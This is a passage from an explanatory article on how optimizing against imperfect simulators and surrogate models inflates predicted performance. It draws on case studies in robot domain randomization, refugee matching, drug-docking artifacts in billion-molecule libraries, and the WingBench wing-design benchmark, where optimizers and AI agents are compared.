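SPOTA's limit also applies only to machines that resemble the random simulators. All the methods did worse on the real cart than in simulation, which Muratore and colleagues attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. If no simulator in the set includes a worn gear, drawing more simulators from it cannot reveal the loss in performance that the wear causes.

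A year later, part of the same group used real trials to choose how to randomize the simulator. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, trained a policy, measured its performance on the real robot, and used the result to choose new averages and spreads for the simulator's masses, friction and other parameters. Training stopped when performance on the robot passed a threshold, or after a set number of rounds.

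On a pendulum swing-up task, fixed and adapted randomization both usually succeeded, but results varied much more with fixed randomization. The final averages for the pendulum's masses and lengths were all within 10% of the nominal values, yet policies trained only on the nominal values failed completely. Adapted randomization did better than fixed when a robot arm had to swing a ball into a cup.

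### An accurate model with a worthless optimum

Bastani and colleagues examined the case where the error comes entirely from the model. They surveyed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model from data and used it to improve decisions. Of these, 53 also used a model to estimate the improvement, and 35 used the same model for both. Most of the researchers who defended this practice pointed to the model's accuracy, its stability or its calibration, meaning that its predictions match average outcomes. Some trained a separate model on held-out data for the evaluation.

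To show that these defences can fail, Bastani and colleagues constructed an example with one adjustable setting, $t$, between 0 and 1. The setting could be the speed of a rotor that produces more power the faster it turns, until it starts to shake apart just below top speed. The true output rises linearly from 0 at $t = 0$ to 100 at $t = t_0$, then falls linearly to 0 at $t = 1$.

An analyst has unlimited, noise-free measurements at randomly chosen speeds and fits a straight line through the origin. The least-squares slope is the average of $t$ times output, divided by the average of $t^2$, which equals $50(1+t_0)$. Because the line rises over the whole range, the analyst selects $t=1$, where the true output is zero.

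| Peak $t_0$ | Variation in output that the line explains | Predicted output at $t=1$ | True output at $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61% | 95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 99.95 | 0 |

The better the model fits the data, the more it overstates performance at the speed the optimizer chooses. With the peak at 0.99, the line underestimates performance at a randomly chosen speed by a quarter of a point on average. Almost all of its serious errors are in the top 1% of speeds, where the optimizer makes its choice.

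Sample splitting is meant to prevent this by using half the measurements to fit a model that chooses the speed and the other half to fit a second model that predicts the output at that speed. If the errors were random noise, the second model's error at the chosen speed would be independent of the choice and would average zero. But here both halves give the same line, so the second model also predicts 99.5 at top speed. Resampling and refitting a hundred times would give 99.5 every time, which an analyst could easily mistake for confirmation.

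Bastani and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated, which is true only if the check is coarse. With the peak at 0.99, predicted output averages 94.5 over the fastest tenth of the speeds and true output averages 90.9, a gap few people would find alarming. Over the fastest hundredth, predicted output averages 99 and true output averages 50. An analyst could therefore discover the problem by checking predictions very close to the selected design, if there are measurements there.

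A straight line is an obviously poor model of this rotor, but a more flexible model may not solve the problem. Bastani and colleagues constructed another example to show this. The model family includes the true model, but the analyst uses *regularization*, which keeps a model's coefficients small so that it doesn't fit noise.

An agency sends refugees to town A or town B, and nearly all of them have gone to B. In both towns, a refugee's outcome equals $bx$ plus noise, where $x$ is a personal characteristic such as a test score. The data aren't enough to tell whether $x$ matters in both towns or only in B, because almost nobody went to A. Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, splits the effect equally, with half applying in both towns and half only in B.

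The fitted model predicts that people with negative $x$ would do better in A. Their true outcome there is $bx$, but the model predicts $bx/2$, which is higher. If $x$ follows a standard bell curve, sending each person to the town with the better prediction appears to raise the average outcome by about $0.2b$, but the true gain is zero. Predictions from models trained on separate samples agree because regularization divides the effect in the same way each time.

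More data would solve the problem in this example if the share of people sent to A stayed constant. In the proof, that share shrinks as the sample grows, so the data never become informative enough about A.

### Simulated and real refugees

Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee matching on a realistic scale, with 43 locations, 33,000 refugees for training the models and 1,000 to place. They designed the outcomes so that no assignment could change the expected employment rate. A method like the one behind an influential 2018 matching proposal still predicted a gain of around 60%.

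Bastani and colleagues also retrained the models on resampled versions of the training data and used the retrained models to evaluate the assignments. The false gain stayed just as large for LASSO, a regularized regression. It shrank but remained large for gradient-boosted trees, and mostly disappeared for a type of random forest. They warn against trusting the random forest on this basis, because it had sizable errors in other versions of the simulation.

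The simulation doesn't show that the gains predicted for real refugees are false, and a team that includes three of the seven people who wrote the 2018 proposal has since checked them. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used the outcomes of refugees whom an agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. The original model predicted that employment would rise by 13.2 percentage points, from 33.7%. Three estimates based on these outcomes put the increase at 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points.

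Bansak and colleagues find no evidence of over-optimism. They suggest that their models may have understated the differences between locations, which would work against the optimizer's curse much as shrinkage does. The check is reassuring but imprecise, since the 95% intervals for two of the three estimates include zero. The original prediction may well have been about right, but nobody could have confirmed that by retraining the model.

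### A hundred reruns

The normal model shows how much a designer can gain from rerunning a simulator that has both kinds of error. Suppose the true values of a thousand candidates average 70 with a standard deviation of 3. The sampling noise in one run has a standard deviation of 3, the model error has a standard deviation of 4, and both are independent of the true values and of each other.

The top score averages 88.9. The selected design's true value averages 75.0, so its score is too high by 13.9, of which 5.0 is sampling noise and 8.9 is model error.

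| Runs used to score the selected design | Average score | Standard error from noise | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original run | 88.9 | not meaningful after selection | 75.0 |
| 100 fresh runs | 83.9 | 0.3 | 75.0 |
| 10,000 fresh runs | 83.9 | 0.03 | 75.0 |

A hundred fresh runs remove the 5.0 points of noise but leave the 8.9 points of model error. The resulting estimate of 83.9 ± 0.3 is accurate for the simulator, but the design's real performance is 30 standard errors worse.

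The designer could instead run all thousand candidates a hundred times each before choosing. This raises the selected design's average true value only from 75.0 to 75.8, while its average model error grows from 8.9 to 10.4. Averaging the runs removes almost all the noise, so differences in model error have more influence on which design is chosen.

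## What happened when drug-docking libraries grew to billions of molecules?

As docking libraries grew from millions of molecules to billions, the molecules that chemists picked from near the top of the ranking mostly did better in laboratory tests. But the very top filled with molecules that scored well only because of flaws in the docking program. In one search of more than a billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100 had the same chemical mistake in their structures.

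### How docking works

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, usually in a pocket on its surface. A *docking* program predicts which molecules will fit. It places each molecule in a computer model of the pocket, tries thousands of positions and shapes, and estimates the energy of each from the contacts between atoms, the electrical attraction and the energy needed to strip away the surrounding water. The best result becomes the molecule's score. Chemists then make and test a few dozen or a few hundred of the high-scoring molecules.

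A docking program has to use rough approximations to get through a large library. DOCK, which all the studies below used, gives scores in units of binding energy, but they aren't realistic energies. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, counted a molecule as a high scorer if it scored −83 kilocalories per mole or lower (lower energies mean tighter binding). The strongest binder they found has a real binding energy of about −9 kilocalories per mole.

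Chemists therefore use only the ranking, and subtracting true values from scores would not give a meaningful disappointment. They instead measure the *hit rate*, the share of tested molecules that bind at least as strongly as some cutoff. They usually express binding strength as an inhibition constant, $K_i$, which is roughly the concentration at which the molecule occupies half the copies of the protein. A lower $K_i$ means a stronger binder.

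Docking is a good test of the effect of adding candidates, because the libraries have grown enormously while the scoring has changed little. In 2016 chemists could choose from about 3.5 million molecules that suppliers had in stock. Suppliers now also list molecules that nobody has made but that they can probably make to order from standard building blocks. These numbered over 29 billion by 2023 and, according to Mailhot and colleagues, close to 100 billion in 2026.

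### Better scores and more artifacts

Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked between 344 million and about 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins: a dopamine receptor, a serotonin receptor and the sigma-2 receptor. The sigma-2 calculation took 740,000 processor hours. They then drew random subsets of the results, from 100,000 molecules up to a billion, and looked at the best 5,000 scores in each subset.

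Above a million molecules, each tenfold increase in library size improved the top scores by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. If scores followed a bell curve, the cutoff for the top 5,000 would go from 2.6 standard deviations better than average in a library of a million to 4.4 in a library of a billion, with the last tenfold increase adding about three quarters as much as the first. So the real distribution seems to have a somewhat fatter tail than a bell curve at its good end.

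The score of the single best molecule in each subset improved faster than those of the rest of the top 5,000. When Lyu and colleagues inspected these leading molecules, they found that most scored well because they exploited gaps in the scoring, not because they fit the protein especially well. They call such molecules "cheating" artifacts.

The gaps differed between proteins. For the dopamine receptor, the artifacts were mostly molecules bent into strained shapes that they would rarely adopt in reality. For sigma-2, the program underestimated the energy needed to separate some molecules from water. For sigma-2 and the serotonin receptor, some molecules had the wrong electrical charges on their atoms or were in the wrong *tautomer*, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. Over 98% of the top 100 molecules for sigma-2 were wrong tautomers. Artifacts almost disappeared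 beyond the top 100,000.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artifacts, which are concentrated at the top of the list of high scorers, from the much larger number of molecules that score somewhat too well because the scoring is approximate. Those molecules occur throughout the list.

Researchers can usually fix a gap once they find it, but rare artifacts seldom show up in the control tests that precede a large search. One control test for the serotonin receptor used 47 molecules known to activate it and 2,050 decoys unlikely to bind. If one molecule in 100,000 were an artifact, a set of that size would have a 2% chance of containing any.

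### A simulation of rare artifacts

Lyu and colleagues give a simplified example of how artifacts fill the top ranks as a library grows. Suppose that 0.001% of the molecules in any library are artifacts and that they outscore everything else. A library of a million molecules contains ten artifacts, which make up a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, so every molecule in the top 100 is an artifact.

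The problem arises because labs test the same number of molecules even as their libraries grow. If a lab tested a thousand times as many molecules when its library grew a thousandfold, the share of artifacts among those tested would stay the same.

One remedy is to test molecules from a wider range of ranks. Lyu and colleagues divided the top million into five ranges (1–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000, 10,001–100,000 and 100,001–1,000,000) and picked 20 molecules from each. Under the simplified example's assumptions, this gives the following results.

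| Library size | Artifacts in the library | Artifacts in the top 100 | Artifacts among 100 picks spread over the five ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 million | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 | 60 |

Their full simulation is less extreme because it draws the scores at random, from a bell curve for ordinary molecules and, for artifacts, from either a uniform or an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest or smallest of many draws. They varied the proportion of artifacts and the size of the library, repeated each setting 20 times and counted the artifacts among the top 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 molecules. With both artifact distributions, artifacts came to dominate the top of the list as the library grew. In the larger libraries, spreading the picks reduced the share of artifacts from 100% to between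 25% and 50%.

The simulation assumes that artifacts are equally common in libraries of every size and that their scores follow distributions chosen for the simulation. It therefore shows how quickly artifacts would fill the top ranks as libraries grow, but not how common they are for a new protein. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a lab able to test only a few hundred of the top-ranked molecules will "inevitably begin to falter" as libraries approach a billion. That prediction applies to labs that take molecules straight from the top of the list, which few labs do.

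Spreading the picks also means testing molecules with worse scores. In a library of a million, the last range covers the bottom 90% of the list, so a fifth of the tests would go to nearly random molecules. The method makes sense only if the library is so large that even the top million are good candidates.

### Laboratory tests

The first direct test of whether larger libraries give better results used AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist penicillin and related antibiotics. An earlier search had docked 99 million molecules and tested 44, of which five inhibited the enzyme, a hit rate of 11%. In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), Liu, Mailhot and colleagues docked 1.7 billion molecules and tested 1,521. They found fifty times as many inhibitors at twice the hit rate, and the inhibitors were more potent and chemically more varied.

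Most of that fiftyfold increase comes from testing 35 times as many molecules. The doubled hit rate is better evidence, but the earlier rate is very uncertain. With five hits in 44 tests, its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 24%, which just includes double the observed rate. When Liu and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the hit rate stabilized only in samples of several hundred molecules, far more than the earlier search had tested.

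Mailhot and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the same enzyme, AmpC, with a library of 13.2 billion molecules. Docking the whole library would have taken too long, so they used ChemSTEP, a search method that docks a random sample and then repeatedly docks molecules resembling the best ones so far. To check what the search missed, they also docked all 360 million negatively charged molecules in the library, since AmpC binds almost nothing else.

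ChemSTEP's search of the larger library gave 27 inhibitors with a $K_i$ below 13 micromolar among 187 tested molecules, compared with 11 among the 187 top-scoring molecules tested in the search of 1.7 billion. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred such comparisons. The best inhibitor from the larger library had a $K_i$ of 0.22 micromolar, against 0.86 for the best of the 187 from the smaller library.

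The search of 1.7 billion molecules had found a stronger inhibitor, at 0.46 micromolar. It ranked 391st by score among the molecules tested, so a lab that tested only the top 187 would have missed it.

The evidence from a second protein is weaker. Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, searched for molecules that bind to a receptor involved in inflammation and the immune response. They docked 7 million in-stock molecules, then 1.6 billion molecules, then 2.6 billion make-on-demand molecules. In the laboratory, they first tested whether a molecule displaced at least 30% of a radioactive compound that binds to the receptor, then measured the binding strength of some of the molecules that passed.

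| Library | Receptor shape | Molecules tested | Passed the first test | Confirmed binders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Active | 34 | 8 | 6 |
| 1.6 billion | Active | 151 | 49 | 16 |
| 2.6 billion | Inactive | 290 | 89 | 49 |

Rachman and colleagues report in their abstract that the hit rate "and especially hit affinity improved" between the smallest and the largest library. But the overall rate of confirmed binders was about the same, at 6 in 34 and 49 in 290. The hit rate improved only when they compared molecules with the better scores. The middle row is hard to interpret because that search tried fewer positions for each molecule, and they measured the binding strength of only 22 of the 49 molecules that passed.

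The strongest molecules from the largest library were much more potent than the strongest from the smallest. The best *agonist*, a molecule that activates the receptor, bound over 14 times as strongly. But 290 molecules were tested from the largest library and only 34 from the smallest, so the larger group would contain the strongest binder about 90% of the time even if both groups came from the same distribution. The share of tested molecules with a $K_i$ of one micromolar or less was similar in both groups, at 10 in 290 and at least 1 in 34.

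Rachman and colleagues acknowledge that 34 compounds are too few for a firm comparison. With six hits, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 8% to 34%, so the larger library could be twice as good or half as good. They also note that the two searches used different shapes of the receptor, and that docking scores were very weakly correlated with binding strength.

All of these studies come from Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, and its collaborators. Shoichet and Irwin have co-founded companies that use or sell docking, according to the disclosures in the 2023 paper. A comparison by an unconnected group would be worth more than another from the same lab, though these ties are no reason to dismiss the existing results, some of which are unflattering.

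### Why both findings can hold

The top 100 molecules are the best 1 in 100,000 in a library of 10 million, but the best 1 in 10 million in a library of a billion. Mailhot and colleagues fitted curves to the results of three earlier docking searches and found that hit rates were highest at around the top 1 in 100,000. In their experience, artifacts begin to appear when the selection is stricter than the top 1 in a million.

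By that measure, a lab with 10 million molecules can test its top 100, but a lab with a billion should look around rank 10,000, because the first thousand or so may contain many artifacts. A larger library has more good candidates, but they are further down the list.

These curves suggest that once a library can supply a hundred molecules at the best level, adding more shouldn't help a lab that chooses by score alone. But the library of 13.2 billion molecules did better than the one of 1.7 billion. This is probably because it had about eight times as many molecules above the same score cutoff, which gave chemists more to choose from when they applied other criteria.

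Those other criteria remove most of the high-scoring molecules. In the largest cannabinoid search, 164 million molecules passed the score cutoff. Computer filters for strained shapes, missing hydrogen bonds and similar faults, along with a check on distance to a key part of the receptor, cut these to 75,003. Grouping similar molecules and removing those that resembled known drugs for the receptor left about 5,000, from which the chemists picked 327 by eye. The supplier managed to make 290 of them. The reported hit rates therefore measure docking combined with filters and expert judgement, and are little guide to how the top-scoring molecules would perform without that selection.

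The number of artifacts also depends on the protein. Among 727 top-scoring molecules from the search of 1.7 billion against AmpC, over 96% had the negative charge that the enzyme requires. Most of the rest were artifacts, and a rule requiring that charge removed them. No equally simple rule would have removed the wrong tautomers at the top of the sigma-2 list.

Filters are much less effective against ordinary overestimates. Of the 241 molecules that Mailhot and colleagues made and tested after all their screening, 135 didn't inhibit AmpC even at a lenient cutoff of 400 micromolar. Lyu and colleagues say that spreading the picks won't help with this kind of error.

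A high score may also be more reliable when similar molecules score well. ChemSTEP tends to reach large families of similar molecules first, and Mailhot and colleagues found that stopping the search early gave higher hit rates, especially for strong inhibitors. They suggest that the larger families hold more promise. This fits with shrinkage, since the score of a molecule with many high-scoring relatives should need less correction than that of an isolated one. But an error shared by the whole family would inflate all its members' scores.

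### Filtering with a second method

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking*, rescored the top molecules with methods based on different physics to find artifacts. Chemists already do similar checks in the laboratory. *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a Practical Fragments blog post about the paper, notes that combining several experimental methods is the best way to avoid artifacts.

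Wu and colleagues used two kinds of calculation. An *implicit solvent model* treats the water around the protein as a continuous medium and recalculates how much the water helps or hinders binding. *Absolute binding free energy perturbation*, which is much slower, simulates the molecule gradually disappearing from the pocket and, separately, from plain water, then calculates the strength of binding from the difference between the two. In tests on earlier results for nine proteins, the new scores lowered the rank of high-ranking molecules that didn't bind and had relatively little effect on those that did.

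The researchers then tried the approach on new molecules from the very top of the AmpC rankings. They had 128 made, 39 of which were likely artifacts based on their second scores and 89 of which looked plausible.

| Group | Molecules tested | Inhibited AmpC at up to 200 micromolar |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely artifacts | 39 | None |
| Plausible | 89 | 57% |

If flagging had been no better than chance, about 40% of the flagged molecules would have worked, so the separation between flagged and plausible molecules is too clear to be luck. Nineteen of the plausible molecules had a $K_i$ below 50 micromolar.

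The experiment shows that the flagged molecules were bad choices, but not how many artifacts passed the filter. About 38 of the 89 plausible molecules also failed. Some may be ordinary overestimates and others may be artifacts that scored well on both methods, but the hit rates alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

How many artifacts get past a second method depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose again that a library of a billion molecules contains 10,000 artifacts with the best docking scores. If the second method also overrates 1% of them, 100 remain, enough to fill the top 100. If it overrates 0.1%, ten remain. If its failures are as rare as docking's and unrelated to them, it overrates one molecule in 100,000, and most likely no artifacts remain.

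The same reasoning applies to ordinary errors. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of the two methods, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. If the errors are bell-shaped and independent of true value, the second error splits into a part that follows the first and a remainder $u$ that has nothing to do with it:

$$e_2 = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\,e_1 + u .$$

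Picking the winner by its first score favors a large $e_1$ but not a large $u$, so $u$ still averages zero. The winner's second score is therefore too high on average by $\rho\,\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ times the average overestimate in its first score.

The next table uses the earlier example of a thousand candidates, where the true values and both kinds of error each have a standard deviation of 1. The candidate with the best first score averages 4.58 on that score and 2.29 in true value. The last column shows the results when the designer chooses by the average of the two scores instead.

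| Correlation between errors | Winner's second score | True value if chosen by the average of both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 3.44 | 2.45 |
| 0.9 | 4.35 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

If the two scores have independent errors, the second gives an unbiased estimate of the winning design's performance and helps the designer choose better. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the second score improves neither the estimate nor the choice by much. At a correlation of 1, it is no better than rerunning the first simulator with no random draws.

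Even methods with very different physics can share errors if they start from the same data. For example, if both are given the wrong tautomer of a molecule, the second method may correctly calculate that this form binds well, although the molecule hardly ever takes that form in water. Both methods may also use the same model of the pocket, and if the real protein has a slightly different shape, both can be wrong about the same molecules. A designer who wants the methods' errors to be independent therefore has to check their inputs as well as their equations.

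## What happens when optimizers and AI agents search for better wings?

In WingBench, optimizers that used all their surrogate queries before testing only their top-scoring designs usually found no wing that the fluid-dynamics code could score. A similar optimizer that used each test result to adjust where it searched next found such a wing in every search at two of the three loads, and the wings were almost as good.

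### The task

Yang and colleagues ask for a wing that carries a fixed load at three speeds, from 79% to 85% of the speed of sound. The task comes in three versions, with a low, a nominal and a high load. A wing's score is the geometric mean of its lift-to-drag ratios at the three speeds. A design counts as valid only if the fluid-dynamics code returns a usable result at all three speeds.

The optimizer tests up to 32 wings with that code and receives each wing's score or type of failure before choosing the next. At set points, it also names the one wing it would hand to a user. Yang and colleagues grade that wing separately and hide the grade from the optimizer, so the grade can't influence the search. They report how many searches end with a valid wing and how good the valid wings are. The second figure alone could mislead because it leaves out every search that failed.

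### Why the surrogate is optimistic where the search goes

AeroTransformer, the benchmark's surrogate, was trained on 4,239 wings and 28,856 flow solutions. *SuperWing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks of this kind have an error of only 2.5 drag counts on wings held back from training, where one count is 0.0001 in drag coefficient. The best wings at nominal load have a drag coefficient of about 0.0124, so an error of that size would change their lift-to-drag ratio by about 2%.

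The held-back wings came from the same collection as the training wings, but the search can go outside it. An optimizer can move each of the 38 variables up to 3.5 standard deviations from the SuperWing average. Those limits contain 93% of the SuperWing designs, but a random design within them is typically about twice as far from the average as a SuperWing design.

Yang and colleagues attribute the surrogate's overly optimistic predictions to the optimizer's curse. They note that its errors vary most for designs far from the training data, and that optimization moves toward those designs. Selecting the highest predictions therefore favors unusual wings, as in the earlier example of ten unusual designs among 990 familiar ones.

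The same selection can favor wings that can't be simulated. AeroTransformer learned only from flow calculations that had converged, and it returns a prediction for any wing, even one that the mesh program can't handle. Its predictions therefore don't penalize wings whose simulations would fail. If the shapes with the best predictions are also hard to mesh, the search will favor them.

A second model that predicts failures could help, but it can be unreliable on the wings that optimizers propose. Yang and colleagues trained three such models on the outcomes of 4,544 attempted SuperWing designs, and measured how often each one ranked a failing design as riskier than a working one. On SuperWing designs held out of training, the rate was 65% to 71%. On the optimizers' wings, it was 41% to 52% at low load, no better than chance, and 51% to 75% at the other loads. The failure models had the same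 weakness as the surrogate because they had also learned from ordinary wings.

Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps on other shapes in *ShapeBench*, a benchmark that searches only on surrogates and uses the slower codes only to check the final designs. The surrogate for airfoils, the cross-sections of wings, has an average drag error of 0.4% to 2% on ordinary cases. It differed from the reference code by about 9% on the airfoil that won a search for the highest lift-to-drag ratio, and by up to 18% on some of the airfoils tried during the search. Part of the increase comes from dividing predicted lift by predicted drag, which can amplify errors.

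For cars, every optimizer in ShapeBench found designs with very low predicted drag, and every winning car had an unrealistic, drooping rear. The benchmark's diagnostic program flagged these cars as likely products of surrogate error. ShapeBench has no fluid-dynamics check for cars, so the size of the error is unknown.

### Testing the archive or changing the search

Three of WingBench's optimizers generate wings with the same algorithm, CMA-ES. It draws designs from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the designs that scored best. The three optimizers differ in how they use the fluid-dynamics tests.

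The *no-feedback* version makes all 4,096 surrogate queries first, archives the 64 best wings, and tests the top 32 in order. The *selection-only* version builds the same archive but uses each test result to choose which archived wing to test next. The *feedback-guided* version makes 128 surrogate queries, tests one wing, uses the result to correct the score, and then continues the search with the corrected score.

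For a wing $x$ with surrogate score $s(x)$, the corrected score is

$$m(x) = \ln p(x) + \ln s(x) + \hat\delta(x) + \text{a bonus for uncertainty}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the estimated chance that the test returns a valid score, and $\hat\delta(x)$ is the estimated logarithm of the ratio of the fluid-dynamics score to the surrogate score. Both estimates come from the tests so far and 62 earlier results the optimizer starts with. Without the bonus, $m(x)$ is roughly the logarithm of the wing's expected score, counting a failure as zero. The selection-only version also uses this formula, but only to rank wings already in its archive.

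The study includes two more optimizers. One uses the same feedback with *differential evolution*, which makes new designs by combining existing ones. The other, SMAC3, doesn't have the surrogate or the 62 earlier results, so it learns only from its own 32 tests. Each optimizer ran ten searches per load. The table shows how many searches ended with a valid wing, followed by the mean lift-to-drag ratio of those wings.

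| Optimizer | Low load | Nominal load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, no feedback | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10; 33.22 | 5 of 10; 32.12 |
| CMA-ES, selection only | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10; 33.22 | 5 of 10; 32.12 |
| CMA-ES, feedback-guided | 6 of 10; 16.76 | 10 of 10; 33.04 | 10 of 10; 31.64 |
| Differential evolution, feedback-guided | 10 of 10; 17.52 | 10 of 10; 31.09 | 10 of 10; 27.05 |
| SMAC3, no surrogate | 9 of 10; 10.56 | 7 of 10; 17.00 | 6 of 10; 12.82 |

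At nominal load, the archive methods' valid wings were better by 0.18, but six in ten of their searches found no valid wing. Letting results change the proposals raised CMA-ES's success rate by 57 percentage points, averaged over the three loads (95% interval 37 to 77). Yang and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because their original plan treated the high-load task separately. Each cell also had only ten searches, so even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 69%.

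Testing more of the archive hardly helped. At nominal load, the wing with the highest surrogate score was valid in three of the ten searches. After 32 tests per search, only one more search had found a valid wing. Of all the no-feedback tests at that load, 83 (26%) were valid, and all of them came from those four searches. If the successes had been independent, every search would almost certainly have had at least one. Each archive comes from a single cloud that has converged on one kind of wing, so its members tend to succeed or fail together. This also explains why reordering the archive made no difference to the success rate.

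The feedback-guided version could leave a bad region, and 77% of its tests at nominal load were valid. It also spread its surrogate queries across the whole search instead of making them all at the start, so the experiment compares complete strategies and can't isolate the effect of the correction. Even with feedback, CMA-ES did poorly at low load. Only 14 of its 320 tests there were valid, compared with 93 for differential evolution, which may have kept more variety among its candidates.

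SMAC3's results show how useful the surrogate is despite its optimistic predictions. Without the surrogate, and with many of its 32 tests failing, SMAC3 found wings with about half the lift-to-drag ratio of those found by the best methods at nominal load.

### What the agents did

Yang and colleagues also gave the task to AI agents running on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents could study the SuperWing records, draw wings, write code, train their own predictors and run their own optimizers, within the same limits on surrogate queries and tests. One version worked freely, one wrote a reflection after each result, and one chose among four plans before each test. After four tests, 87 of the 90 agents recommended a valid wing. Neither reflection nor planning consistently beat working freely.

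The free agents continued to 32 tests, and all thirty found at least one valid wing. Their best tested wings averaged 18.23 at low load, 33.04 at nominal load and 30.24 at high load. The nominal average matches that of feedback-guided CMA-ES to two decimal places, although the agents had different starting information and used about half as many surrogate queries.

Yang and colleagues describe a few searches in detail, chosen as examples rather than as a representative sample. In one search at nominal load, the agent ran CMA-ES on AeroTransformer. Its first wing had a predicted score of 32.76 and a tested score of 32.06. Its second had a predicted score of 35.70 and a tested score of 33.15. The predicted score rose by 2.94 but the tested score rose by only 1.09, so the overestimate grew from 0.70 to 2.55.

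The agent then switched to optimizing the predicted score minus 5.083 times the wing's distance from the nearest SuperWing design. The next two wings each scored 33.40. This penalty can change which design wins, as can a safety margin that depends on reliability. But the agent fitted the penalty to two results, and a gain of 0.25 in one search is weak evidence that it works.

Other engineers have built this idea into their methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) trains a surrogate to estimate its own uncertainty and penalizes airfoils with high estimated uncertainty. On two airfoil problems, the method did about as well as optimization with full simulations, in much less time. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) designs an aircraft's shape together with its manoeuvres, and requires the model to be reliable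 only in the flight conditions those manoeuvres reach. Requiring reliability in all flight conditions would rule out good designs because the model is unreliable in conditions they never meet.

WingBench's feedback-guided optimizers instead add a bonus for uncertainty. This makes sense while tests remain, because the result of testing an uncertain wing improves the next choice. If someone will build a wing without testing it, its score should include a penalty for uncertainty.

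Agents also introduced new errors by building their own models. In another nominal-load search, an agent built an extra predictor, which gave scores of 34.11, 34.35 and 34.84 for three successive wings. These scores were about 12% too high, while AeroTransformer's predictions were within 0.5% of the tested scores. The agent noticed the error and stopped relying on its predictor.

Distrusting the surrogate can also delay the testing of good designs. In a high-load search, an agent put off testing one family of wings, partly because the surrogate's high scores for it conflicted with other evidence. When it finally tested a wing from that family, AeroTransformer predicted 24.85, the agent's own models predicted 22.91, and the fluid-dynamics code returned 24.89.

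### What the agents knew at the start

Before any fluid-dynamics test, 64 of the 90 wings the agents recommended were valid, compared with 7 to 13 out of 30 for each of the four surrogate-assisted optimizers. Feedback from these tests therefore can't explain the difference.

The agents had better information about which wings work. They could read the SuperWing records directly, and one agent used them to estimate how well a wing would mesh. The optimizers used those records only indirectly, through AeroTransformer's predictions. The optimizers also had 62 earlier fluid-dynamics results that the agents lacked, but the no-feedback version did not use them.

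The agents had also searched the surrogate less. The free agents had used an average of 913 queries by their fourth test, whereas the archive methods used all 4,096 before their first. The agents' valid first recommendations at nominal load averaged 28 to 29, well below the archive methods' 33.2, which is consistent with a more cautious choice of wing. But searching less doesn't by itself make a wing valid. Feedback-guided CMA-ES had also made few queries when it recommended its first wings, and at nominal load only three of ten were valid, with an average of 23.6.

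The language model may also have contributed general knowledge of what wings look like. Separating this knowledge from the effect of the records would require giving agents and optimizers the same data, which nobody has done in this benchmark. All the agents used the same model, so the results can't show whether a more capable one would do better or worse.

Small differences between the agent versions are weak evidence that one works better than another. Before the first test, the reflecting agents had no result to reflect on, yet 23 of their 30 wings were valid, compared with 18 of the free agents' 30.

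### What a failed test means

Across both studies, 4,009 of the 6,629 gradings returned no score. In about two thirds of these failures, the mesh program rejected the wing or stopped before finishing, so the flow code never calculated its lift or drag. A meshing failure doesn't show that the wing would fly badly.

The mesh program handled 999 of 1,000 SuperWing wings that had worked before, so it isn't generally unreliable. But when Yang and colleagues reran 1,913 wings that had failed, using 129 mesh layers instead of the usual 81, they got an acceptable mesh for 605 of them. Nobody has yet calculated the flow around those 605 wings, and some may be good.

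Time limits on building the mesh or calculating the flow caused 31% of the optimizers' failures, and a faster computer might have turned some of them into successes. The main comparison would probably still hold. Depending on how the timed-out cases would have ended, 53% to 66% of the feedback-guided CMA-ES tests would have been valid, compared with 21% to 43% of the no-feedback tests.

Even a valid score can be wrong, because the fluid-dynamics code that produces it is also a simulator. The code's results are very repeatable. When Yang and colleagues evaluated the same wing more than once, the runs agreed on whether it was valid in 800 of 809 cases, and one regraded wing got the same score to the last digit. The best tested wing will therefore keep its score if it is run through the same code again. But an optimizer that picks the best of 32 tested wings also selects for errors in that code,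 and nobody has built the winning wings.

The score also covers only lift and drag. The winning wings are thin, swept and long for their width, and the task includes no penalty for the weight of a structure strong enough to support such a wing. Six of the sixteen best wings that Yang and colleagues list have the same ratio of length to width, 12.49, which suggests that the searches had reached the limit of the permitted range.

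### Errors at the edge of the design space

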